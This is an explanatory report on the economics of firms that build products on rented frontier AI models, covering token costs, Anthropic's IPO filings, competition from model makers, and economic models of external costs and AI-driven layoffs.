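# Building businesses on frontier AI models: private incentives and collective safety

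## What does it mean to build a business on a frontier AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Few companies train such models, because training one costs more than almost any business could spend, but anyone with a credit card can pay to use one. Most businesses that sell AI products pay a model maker, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, to use one of its frontier models, and add their own software, data and customer service. In this report, an "application firm" is any such business, whether it is one freelancer or a bank.

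The arrangement has made a lot of money for people on both sides. It also raises a question about safety, because each firm may gain by using the strongest model it can get in as many ways as it can, while part of the risk from AI falls on people who neither own the firm nor buy from it.

### One request, from the customer to the model maker

Suppose a lawyer wants to check a supplier's contract. She opens a contract-review application and uploads the document. The application firm's software combines the contract, her law firm's rules about acceptable terms, and a set of instructions she never sees into a much longer text. It sends this text to the model through an API, the interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's. The model handles text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. The model maker charges for the tokens that go in and, at a higher rate,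 for the tokens that come out.

The application firm pays little for each job. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, gives the prices for autumn 2026. A million input tokens cost $2 on the fast, cheap Sonnet 5.5, $4 on the stronger Opus 5.5, and $10 on Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells for long and demanding projects. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on all three. If the contract, rules and instructions come to 20,000 tokens and the model's comments to 2,000, the firm pays 12 cents on Opus, 8 for input and 4 for output. The same job costs 6 cents on Sonnet and 30 cents on Fable.

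That is the price of a single call. An agent, a model that works through a task in steps using software tools, may make dozens of calls to finish one job. Thirty calls of this size on Opus would cost $3.60, before any discount Anthropic gives for input it has already processed. The application firm's bill therefore grows as its customers hand over more work, even if the number of customers stays the same.

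Businesses often buy access to a model through a cloud company. Large firms already buy computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and many find it easier to add a model to an existing account than to take on a new supplier. The cloud company collects the payment and keeps a share. Reuters estimated that share for 2025 at about 16 cents in the dollar, or $351 million on roughly $2.16 billion of sales, according to the Chinese financial journalist 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. At that rate Amazon would keep about 2 of the 12 cents.

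Anthropic records the full 12 cents as revenue and the 2 cents as a selling cost, arguing that it sets the price and delivers the service. According to the same account, OpenAI has told investors and staff that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic says it follows established accounting rules. The dispute matters for any comparison of the two companies' revenue.

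Some of the remaining 10 cents then goes back to where the 2 cents went. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, resell its models and supply much of its computing. They also train models that compete with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and terms, which might affect how they allocate computing and which products they promote.

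Nobody in this chain sees all of it. The lawyer knows what is at stake in the contract but may not know which model processed it. The application firm picks the model, writes the instructions and decides whether a person checks the result. The model maker sets the limits on what the model will do for all its customers, but knows little about the office where somebody acts on the answer.

### Three kinds of builder

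Some builders work alone. Maor Shlomo, an Israeli programmer, started Base44 by himself in early 2025. Its customers describe an app in plain language, and Base44 uses rented models, including Claude, to write the code. Wix, which sells website-building tools, bought the business that June for about $80 million. By then Shlomo had hired a handful of people. The case is famous because it is unusual. A more typical lone builder is a freelancer who sells a small tool to a few dozen clients.

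A typical start-up built on a frontier model sells the model plus a workflow. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software much like the lawyer's application above, rents the model's ability to read and draft, and adds everything that makes this ability useful in a law office. Sacra cites a Forbes report from November 2026 that Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal. A model maker can evidently start competing with its own customer, and the customer can take at least some of its business elsewhere.

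PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, was well established before frontier AI models existed, and is now putting Claude into its own operations and its work for clients. Sacra mentions one reported result, an insurance underwriting process that went from ten weeks to ten days, but a single success story from a firm that sells such projects is weak evidence about the average project. If its supplier failed, PwC could go back to doing the work more slowly, as long as its staff still knew how, whereas Base44 and Spellbook would have little to sell without a model.

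### Who sells the models, and what "open-weight" means

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest models. Many businesses buy from more than one of them and move work between models as new releases change which one does a given job best. All three companies keep the weights of these models private. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds, and whoever holds them controls the model.

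A company that keeps the weights can change the price, replace the model with a newer one, or close a customer's account. It can also sell one model to different people under different conditions. Anthropic does this with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share an underlying model, according to Sacra. They differ in their safeguards, the measures that stop a model from doing harm, and Anthropic restricts Mythos to trusted programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

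The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. The leading open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, far too many for an ordinary office computer, so most businesses rent it from a hosting company. Fireworks, an American host, runs it on servers in the United States and keeps none of the customer's data.

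A firm that rents Kimi from a host is in a different position from one that rents Claude, because several hosts can compete to run Kimi and Moonshot cannot take the model away from any of them. A firm can also train Kimi further for its own purposes, as Cursor, a maker of programming tools, did when it built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier version. The same freedom creates safety risks, because Moonshot cannot repair or recall copies that other people hold, and anyone who has the weights can try to train the safeguards out.

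### How much of the economy is involved

The best official figures on how many U.S. businesses use AI come from a Census Bureau survey that runs every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17 to 20 percent between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026. TechInformed, reporting on a government working paper that uses the same survey, gives just over 21 percent for the second quarter. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* says the share had reached a quarter by December.

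These figures are not comparable with older ones. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). More firms answer yes to the broader question, so some of the growth in a chart that spans that date comes from the change in wording.

Larger firms are also more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but 32 percent when the researchers weighted each firm by its number of employees. This means that firms using AI somewhere employed about a third of the workforce, not that a third of workers used it. The survey also doesn't measure how many firms build on frontier models, because a bakery that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts the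 same as Spellbook. The Census figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of application firms, and it is probably well above the true figure.

The most detailed financial evidence is about one supplier, Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 as a first step towards selling shares to the public, made the company's accounts public. The table combines the revenue that Rijo took from the filing with the share of sales that came through cloud companies. 龙 reported the cloud shares for 2023 to 2025, and the latest comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

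| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share sold through cloud companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 47% |
| January–June 2026 | $16.29 billion | 48% |

Press accounts differ on the dates for the last row. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) dates the 48 percent to January through September. EconoTimes' dating looks more likely, because the financial statements in the October filing stopped at June 30 and Anthropic added the third quarter only in an amendment on November 2 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

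Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, more than in the first half of the year, but growth was slowing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, calculated that revenue rose 47 percent from the previous quarter, down from 144 percent the quarter before, and noted that lower prices and discounts had reduced the total by about $600 million.

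Most of this money comes from businesses that pay by use. According to Sacra's reading of the amended filing, usage charges made up 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up the rest. Just over 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year, and they accounted for 74 percent of revenue. The other 26 percent came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of around $230 each, close to the price of a year of Anthropic's $20-a-month plan.

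The picture for Anthropic's largest customers changed between 2025 and 2026, and accounts that mix the two years are confusing. In 2025, two unnamed customers each brought in 12 percent of its revenue, about $550 million. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) repeated an unconfirmed guess among investors that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, another programming tool. If the guess is right, Anthropic's two largest customers were application firms that also offered its rivals' models.

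According to both McEachran and Sacra, no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together accounted for about 25 percent. The largest customers' share shrank only because everyone else's spending grew faster. The top five spent about $8.3 billion of the $33.2 billion total, an average of nearly $1.7 billion each in nine months, which is three times what either of the top two spent in all of 2025.

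Cloud companies handle nearly half of sales, yet no customer exceeds 10 percent, probably because of the accounting described earlier. If Anthropic treats the firm that uses Claude as the buyer, Amazon counts as a sales channel rather than a customer.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that many of these customers' contracts let them cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Its own spending commitments were about $895 billion, nearly all for computing.

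Investors still bought more shares, at a higher price, than Anthropic had first proposed to sell. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, proposed 825 million shares at $70 to $78. The offering closed at 1.127 billion shares and $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion, most of it for the company and a little for existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on November 19 at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). It was the largest stock listing in history; CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives SpaceX's $75 billion in June as the previous record. Seven companies, including Google and Microsoft, which both resell Claude, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

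### Three terms from economics

An external cost is a cost that someone's choice imposes on people who had no part in it, and that the chooser does not pay for. A bar that plays loud music until three in the morning sells more drinks, but the neighbours lose sleep, and the price of a drink does not reflect that.

Free riding means benefiting from a protection that others provide while contributing little or nothing to it. When residents of a block of flats pool money for a better lock on the front door, anyone who refuses to contribute is just as safe from burglars as the rest. If enough residents refuse for this reason, the lock won't be replaced.

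Collective safety in AI means protecting the public as a whole from accidents, misuse and loss of control. No single firm can secure it alone. Similarly, a household in a row of terraced houses can fit a smoke alarm and clear out its attic, but its safety from fire still depends on its neighbours' wiring.

The contract-review application can cause both private and external harm. If it misses a bad clause, the lawyer's client loses money and the application firm may lose the lawyer's account, so the firm has a commercial reason to prevent such mistakes. If the software leaks the supplier's confidential prices, the supplier has no subscription to cancel, because it never chose the application. It can sue if it finds out where the leak came from and can prove it, and the firm then bears some of the cost. Any loss the supplier cannot recover remains an external cost, which the firm can ignore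 when it decides how much to spend on security.

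## What does a founder or a firm gain, and how long does the gain last?

A small firm that rents a frontier model can sell things it could never have built itself. The model can also write code, draft advertisements and answer customers' questions, so a founder can put off hiring people to do that work. Competitors can rent the same model, which gives the founder a reason to start this year rather than next.

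### More founders, and more of them alone

The most detailed evidence that AI leads people to start firms comes from China. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12 million firm registrations from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into cells of about five square kilometres. Within each city, they compared cells that had an AI patent from the 2010s with cells that did not, reasoning that people near AI expertise would use ChatGPT more.

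After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, geographic cells with AI patents gained about five more new firms a quarter than cells without them. That adds up to about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6 percent of all new firms in the country. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, and registrations of larger ones fell. Founding teams shrank, and fewer founders had started a company before. Patents in other fields made little difference, so the increase probably isn't just due to inventive areas doing well in general. However, the data don't distinguish firms that found customers from those that never did.

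The American figures are harder to interpret. Applications for the tax numbers that U.S. businesses need rose more than 20 percent in the year to November 2025, according to Marketplace's *New retail business applications are up, according to Census data* (2025). They then levelled off, with 535,041 that November (Census Bureau, 2025) and 534,947 in September 2026 (Census Bureau, *Business Formation Statistics*, 2026). The bureau expects only about 5 percent of the September applicants to become employers within a year, a figure that excludes freelancers with no payroll. Neither the application counts nor the employer projection shows who used AI.

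Product Hunt, a website where people launch software and other users vote on it, records how many people made each product. In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, Kim, Kang and Song (2026) examined about 160,000 launches on the site. The number of launches rose 40 percent between 2022 and 2023. By 2025, launches by solo makers had grown nearly 90 percent more than launches by teams.

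After ChatGPT's release, 97 percent of the solo products had no follow-up launch within a year. The figure was already 95 percent before the release, so AI can't explain much of it. It also counts makers as inactive if they fixed bugs without announcing it on Product Hunt. AI has made it much easier to launch a product alone, but it hasn't helped solo makers reach the top of the rankings, where teams' share of each day's ten top products rose from 50 to 53 percent.

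Carta, whose software tracks who owns start-ups' shares, sees the same trend among its customers. Its *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025) says solo founders started 23.7 percent of new companies in 2019 and 36.3 percent in the first half of 2025. But its *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026) says the share has doubled over ten years, so the rise began well before ChatGPT.

### What a $20 subscription earns

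A hypothetical product sells for $20 a month and uses $8 of tokens per customer. The firm keeps $12, a gross margin of 60 percent, and pays all its other costs out of that. With 1,000 customers it has $12,000 a month, which is a good income for one person but only $1,200 each if ten people share it.

There is little evidence on real margins, and most of it comes from the press. *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, an article by 鲍 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the programming tool Cursor had annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of about $2.7 billion by mid-2026. Yet its gross margin had long been negative, meaning that customers cost more to serve than they paid. This can easily happen by accident with a flat monthly price, because a customer who runs agents all day pays the same as one who rarely logs in.

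Falling AI costs could let the firm keep more of its revenue. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, according to an estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, output of the quality that cost the firm $8 last year would cost about $0.62 now, and the firm would keep about $19.38 if it still charged $20.

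Other estimates are lower, partly because they measure something different. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price of reaching a fixed score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) also tracked the price of a fixed level of performance. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead estimated how list prices per token changed across the whole range of models, after adjusting for capability. The table applies each estimate to the invented product.

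| Estimate | Fall in one year | Cost now of last year's $8 quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | $0.62 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | $0.80 to $1.60 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 71% | $2.32 |
| Zhu | 40% | $4.80 |

A firm that can shop around for the cheapest adequate model should expect a result near the top of the table. A firm tied to one supplier may do worse than the bottom row, because model makers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Zhu also found no fall in prices between January and July 2026, and could not establish that the price of a completed task, rather than a token, had fallen over the period studied. But the evidence on tasks was weak because it relied on token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026.

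### Why the firm keeps buying the newest model

The firm keeps the saving only if its customers accept last year's quality. Suppose a rival offers a similar product for the same $20 but runs it on the newest model. The firm can upgrade too, keep all 1,000 customers and continue to earn $12,000 a month. If it stays on the old model, it earns $19.38 from each remaining customer, which is more profitable overall unless more than 380 customers leave. If prices fall only at Zhu's rate, the old model still costs $4.80 per customer, and the firm should upgrade once more than 210 leave.

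Even loyal customers won't pay $20 for long, because any other firm can also buy last year's quality for $0.62 and sell it for $5.

Buyers switch models quickly. Zhang and colleagues studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where a business can switch models by changing one line of code. After its first few weeks on sale, a frontier model typically lost half its share of revenue in twelve weeks and 96 percent in a year, although its price hardly changed. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of what it lost.

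Frontier models lost half their share of programming in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in seven months, while their share of translation did not decline. A translation business can probably keep savings that a programming business has to spend on the next model.

OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch models, so they are likely to switch faster than most. But Anthropic's own sales follow a similar pattern. The research firm SemiAnalysis said that about 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released since April, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. Staying at the frontier can also become more expensive, even as matching older models gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

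### Imitators, including the supplier

Anyone who likes a product can pay to use the model behind it. Kim and colleagues warn that launching in public exposes an idea to copying. They found that solo makers' products became more distinctive after ChatGPT's release, but that this advantage faded.

Raising prices is risky too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* that when Cursor raised its prices in 2026, some businesses moved to Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. Others switched instead to open-source software that connects a model to a programmer's files and tools, cutting their bills by up to 97 percent.

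A model maker is an especially dangerous imitator because it gets its tokens at cost. According to 许, SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's gross margin on running its models at 85 percent. At that margin, the invented product's $8 of tokens would cost the model maker $1.20. It could keep $8.80 of the same $10 monthly subscription, while the application firm would keep $2. However, the model maker already earns $6.80 from the tokens it sells to serve each of the application firm's customers, so taking over a customer would gain it only another $2 a month, before it pays for sales and support.

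Anthropic supplied Cursor with models, then became its competitor. In an account that 鲍 retells, an employee said Cursor's API use brought in 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue in Cursor's early days. Before Anthropic released Claude Code, its executives privately assured Cursor's leaders that the tool was more of a research project than a major commercial effort. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's.

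Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had called an urgent staff meeting that January to say that the company must not fall behind and had to build its own models. Cursor also knew that Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, another programming tool, during takeover talks. Cursor's effort to build its own models produced Composer. In April SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Much of this account comes from unnamed employees, who had reason to take Cursor's side.

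The second case is legal software. In late January 2026 Anthropic released free add-ons for its Claude Cowork product, including one that reviewed contracts. Within days, shares in Thomson Reuters had fallen by as much as 18 percent and shares in LegalZoom by nearly 20 percent, according to *After Anthropic, AI’s low-calorie growth is over* (Monasterio, 2026). Those falls measure investors' fears about the future rather than lost customers.

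A model maker could go further and give competing applications slower or less reliable service than its own. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when this would pay. In the model, a single supplier favours its own application if

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is the profit from customers who switch to the supplier's application because it runs better. It is the product of α, the share of an application's quality that comes from the supplier's service; m, the supplier's profit per customer on its own application; S, that application's market share; and s, each competitor's share. The right side is the API revenue at risk if competitors leave, where p is what a competitor pays for access, ρ is the chance that it remains a customer, q is the quality of service it gets, and η measures how strongly its decision to stay depends on that quality.

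In an invented example where α is 0.8, m is 10, S is 0.3 and s is 0.1, the left side of the formula is 1.92. If p is 2, and ρ and q are both 0.9, the right side is 2η. The supplier then profits from favouring its own application only if η is below 0.96, meaning a 1 percent cut in quality drives away less than 0.96 percent of competitors.

So a competitor's best defence is being able to switch suppliers. Besanson's model has only one supplier, and he accepts that software for routing requests between several would weaken the incentive to slow a competitor's service. He rates Anthropic's incentive as low in consumer products and higher in programming tools. None of this is evidence that Anthropic has slowed anyone's service.

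### Can application firms last?

Pessimists see Cursor as proof that application firms can't hold out against model makers. The 钛媒体 opinion piece *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心* argues that Cursor did most of what an application firm can do right, including building its own model and repairing its margin, and still sold itself to a model maker. Monasterio, who runs an insurance AI company called Kalepa, expects many start-ups to fail as Anthropic expands into their markets to pay for its computing commitments. Monasterio doesn't think cheaper tokens will save these start-ups, because lower token prices also make it cheaper for a model maker to offer the same product.

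Monasterio thinks some firms will last if they have something a model maker can't easily copy, such as their own data, physical assets or customers' trust. As Kalepa's chief executive, Monasterio has an obvious interest in believing this, but independent evidence supports part of it. Zhang and colleagues found that old models lost share mainly because applications that customers kept using switched to other models.

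Firms can also make AI suppliers compete for their business. In May 2026, Anthropic's models did 57 percent of the coding work for hundreds of engineers at Rippling, a personnel-software company, and OpenAI's did 16 percent. Within months, OpenAI had undercut Anthropic on price and its models were doing more than half of the work, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*.

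The optimists are probably right about firms that would still have something to sell if every competitor had the same model. Most one-person products don't seem to fit that description, but their makers can still do well by selling early, as Base44's founder did. A $60 billion price is also a good outcome for Cursor's makers.

### What a short window does to testing

How long a firm expects its profit to last affects how much care is worth taking. Suppose the invented product, which makes $12,000 a month, has a 20 percent chance of a serious fault that would end the business soon after launch. Three months of testing would cut the chance to 5 percent. But a model maker will enter the market and wipe out the profit on a fixed date, so testing loses the firm whatever it would have earned during those months. The table gives the expected profit, ignoring the cost of the testing itself.

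| Time until the profit ends | Launch now | Test for three months first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine months | $86,400 | $68,400 |
| Five years | $576,000 | $649,800 |

If the firm's advantage will last five years, it benefits from testing before launch, because a fault would destroy years of income. But if the advantage will last only nine months, the firm does better to launch at once, even though it knows about the risk.

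These sums include only the firm's own losses. If the fault would also cost outsiders $200,000, say by leaking personal data, testing would save them $30,000 on average. Launching at once would then earn the nine-month firm $18,000 more but leave the firm and outsiders $12,000 worse off overall. The firm faces a similar choice whenever it changes models, because tests on the old model don't show how the new one will behave. In programming, that may be every few months.

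## Why can a choice that pays for each firm be bad for all of them?

One firm that launches without testing may cost outsiders a few thousand dollars, but the total becomes serious when thousands of firms make the same choice.

Suppose a launch earns its founder $100,000 and causes $150,000 of expected harm, spread evenly over a million people. Expected harm is an average over what might happen, so a 1 percent chance of a $15 million accident counts as $150,000. The founder is one of the million and bears 15 cents of the expected harm, so a founder who thinks only about money will launch.

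If 10,000 founders decide the same way, together they earn $1 billion and cause $1.5 billion of harm, or $1,500 per person. Each founder is still $98,500 ahead, but the other 990,000 people lose $1,500 each, and the population as a whole is $500 million poorer.

The founders in this example have no financial reason to want a ban, but they would if all the harm fell on the 10,000 of them. Each launch would then cost every founder $15. That is still far less than the $100,000 a founder makes by launching, so they would all launch. Each founder would then lose $150,000 from the 10,000 launches and end up $50,000 worse off than if nobody had launched.

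Most accidents and misuse hurt people outside the firms that profit. The best-developed economic model of AI and collective harm, however, is about lost customers, a cost that falls on the firms themselves.

### The layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask why firms would keep replacing workers with AI even if they could all see that laid-off workers buy less. In their model, N firms of equal size sell the same product, and each chooses what share of its tasks to automate.

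In the paper's main numerical illustration, AI does a task for 30 percent of the worker's wage. If the task pays $100, automating it gives the firm a saving, s, of $70. The worker recovers 30 percent of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, which leaves a loss of $70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry's lost demand, ℓ, is $35.

All the firms sell at the same price, so they share the lost sales equally. If there are five firms, the one that automated the task loses $7 and its competitors lose $28 between them.

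Some tasks are harder to hand over than others. In the model, the extra cost of integrating AI into the next task is k × a, where a is the share of tasks the firm has already automated. If k equals the wage, this cost rises from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. The firm keeps automating until the saving on the next task only just covers the costs that fall on the firm itself:

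s = ℓ/N + k × a, which gives a = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

With five firms, that is (70 − 7) ÷ 100, or 63 percent of tasks. If one owner held all five firms, the whole $35 would count, and the best share would be

a = (s − ℓ) ÷ k = (70 − 35) ÷ 100 = 35 percent

The table applies the formulas to firms with 1,000 tasks each. Workers' income includes the part that new jobs and benefits replace.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Each firm's gain over no automation | Workers' income compared with before |
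| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, or any number acting together | 35% | $6,125 | 76% |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4,594 | 63% |
| 5 | 63% | $2,205 | 56% |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | 51% |

In the bottom row, every firm has cut its costs and none has gained anything. The savings have gone on integration and lost sales.

Even a firm that foresees this outcome does worse by holding back alone. If the other four firms stop at 35 percent, the fifth gains $10,045 by automating 63 percent but only $6,125 by stopping with them. If the other four go to 63 percent, a firm that stops at 35 percent ends up $1,715 worse off than if nobody had automated. Automating 63 percent is therefore each firm's best choice whatever the others do. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone's best choice leaves them all worse off than if they had all held back. All five firms automating 63 percent is also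 an equilibrium, because no firm can do better by changing only its own choice.

### Why the tax works in the model and other remedies don't

A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task charges each firm for the sales its competitors lose. With five firms the tax is $28. A firm saves $70 on a task but pays the $28 tax and loses $7 of its own sales. That leaves $35, so it stops automating at 35 percent. With two firms the tax is $17.50, and with very many it is close to $35.

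The tax by itself would leave firms worse off. Each would automate 350 tasks and pay $9,800 in tax, more than the $6,125 it gains. Firms come out ahead only if the government returns the money in equal payments that don't depend on how much each firm automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend it on wage insurance or retraining for laid-off workers. If that raised the replaced share of their lost income from 30 to 60 percent, ℓ would fall to $20 and the five-firm tax to $16.

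A tax on profits has no such effect. If the government takes a quarter of a firm's profit, the choice that was most profitable before tax is still the most profitable after it.

Agreements between firms fail because each member gains by breaking them. Suppose three of the five firms agree to consider how much their automation reduces one another's sales. Those three would automate 49 percent of tasks, while the other two would stay at 63 percent. Competitors can't easily check how many tasks a firm has automated, and punishing a firm that cheats is difficult because investment in automation is hard to reverse.

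Sharing profits with workers helps a little. The five firms would still automate about 58 percent even if they all gave their workers every dollar of profit, because workers spend only half of that money in the industry.

Basic income fails in the model because everyone receives the same payment, employed or not, so it raises sales by the same amount whether or not a firm automates its next task. Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, argues in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the model's assumptions guarantee this result. He thinks a guaranteed income would let laid-off people retrain, start businesses or wait for a better job, and so recover a larger share of their lost income.

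That is possible, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against treating their result as a judgment on every kind of basic income. But Santens's evidence is weak. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend since 1982, and Santens cites research that found no effect on overall employment and a small rise in part-time work. That suggests the payments don't stop people working, but we can learn little from it about whether somebody who has lost a job to AI finds a better one.

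Santens has a stronger case that automation isn't the harm in itself. If laid-off workers recovered all their income, ℓ would be zero, and 70 percent automation would be best for each firm and for all of them together.

Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI* argues from the left that the tax is too mild for a problem this deep, and calls for society to coordinate investment. The model doesn't support going that far, because in it the tax closes the whole gap.

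### Does the demand really disappear?

The trap depends on the money leaving the industry and not returning. In a widely read essay in February 2026, the investment newsletter Citrini Research predicted a similar collapse in demand across the whole economy. Gerard MacDonell, who runs a research firm, replied that production creates income and that whoever receives it will probably spend or invest it, Finviz reported.

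Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a frictionless economy would work this way. Owners save more of their income than workers do, but the extra saving would lower interest rates and encourage others to borrow and invest. They argue that this adjustment fails when interest rates are already near zero or workers' losses are permanent. Owners also spend more on luxuries, which doesn't help a firm that makes ordinary goods and can't quickly change what it produces.

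If owners spent half their profits in the industry, the five firms would automate 58 percent instead of 63, still far above 35. Shareholders seem to spend much less than half of each dollar they gain. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) uses a Federal Reserve estimate that the highest-earning fifth of Americans spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, and everyone else 7.5 cents.

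Those cents add up when share prices rise a lot. By one estimate, stock-market wealth accounted for about half of the 2 percent growth in U.S. consumption in 2025 (EconoTimes, *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values*, 2026). Owners' spending can therefore support demand across the economy, at least until the market falls.

Calling the lost sales waste has a more basic problem. In the simplest version of the model, firms produce just as much after automating as before, and weaker demand lowers the price. So the $35 that firms lose is $35 that buyers, taken together, save on the same goods. Laid-off workers can afford less, but everyone whose income hasn't changed can afford more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up wages and profits in dollars, which leaves out this gain. They concede that when AI produces more than a worker would, their measure understates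 what people can buy.

Bayraktar notes that price changes can make an economy inefficient when some markets are missing, such as insurance for workers against their skills losing value, but adds that proving this requires a fuller measure of welfare. The model gives good reason to think that firms can compete away their own profits, but weaker reason to think that society as a whole is poorer.

Bayraktar's own model covers the whole economy, including saving, investment and interest rates. In this model, AI's effect on consumption depends on the assumptions. Consumption falls if AI mostly displaces low-skilled workers, makes old equipment obsolete and enriches a few owners, but it rises if AI makes production much more efficient and more people own the gains.

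Bayraktar also made a rough estimate for the United States in 2026. For each dollar of AI profits, shareholders spend about 1.6 cents more and workers in general gain 0.5 cents, while workers exposed to automation lose 2.5 cents. The gains offset about 86 percent of the loss. But Bayraktar chose the two figures for workers as plausible inputs and did not measure them. If workers in general gained 0.9 cents instead of 0.5, the gains would exceed the loss.

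Other changes to the layoff model narrow or widen the gap but don't remove it. If the wage fell to $60 while AI still cost $30, the five firms would automate about 26 percent of tasks, although 9 percent would be best for them as a group. New firms entering the market widen the gap because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. AI that outperforms workers also widens it, because each firm expects to take customers from the others by automating faster, but market shares don't change when they all do it.

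Employment and spending show little sign of the trap yet. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the more than one million job cuts they announced in 2025. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, pointed to rising numbers of software jobs in its rebuttal of the Citrini essay, according to Fortune (2026). *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists wrote in November that a wave of AI layoffs had yet to arrive and that they expected larger effects after 2027.

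Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would count it as evidence for their model if profits fell in the same industries that were laying off large numbers of people. Ordinary cost-cutting should raise profits, at least at first. They suggest looking for this pattern in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They accept that displacement has not been large or fast enough to produce it, so their model is a warning about what could happen rather than a description of 2026.

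### When a temporary push is enough

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) changes one important assumption. Its firms, such as law offices and design studios, already use frontier models and are deciding whether to keep their specialists as well. A team's salaries are a fixed cost, while the model maker charges by use. Clients pay more for work that specialists have shaped and checked, so a firm with a team spends a smaller share of its revenue on the model.

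Suppose a firm with a team keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the model, and pays $100,000 in salaries. An automated firm keeps 50 cents and pays no salaries. The team is worth having if sales exceed $500,000.

Workers spend half their salaries at other local firms, so each firm's sales depend on what the others do. Suppose a firm's sales are $520,000 if every firm keeps its team and $470,000 if every firm automates. Each firm's profit is then $264,000 with teams and $235,000 without. Once every firm has automated, a firm that rebuilt its team while the others didn't would earn $229,000, so none does. But if they all rebuild, none wants to automate again, because automating alone would cut its profit to $260,000.

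The remedy therefore differs between the two models. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms go back to automating too much as soon as the tax ends. In Banerjee and Wang's model, automated firms can pay a charge directly to firms with teams, and the charge can end once the teams are back. Firms also have to expect one another to rebuild. If too few teams are left, rebuilding may cost more than it is worth.

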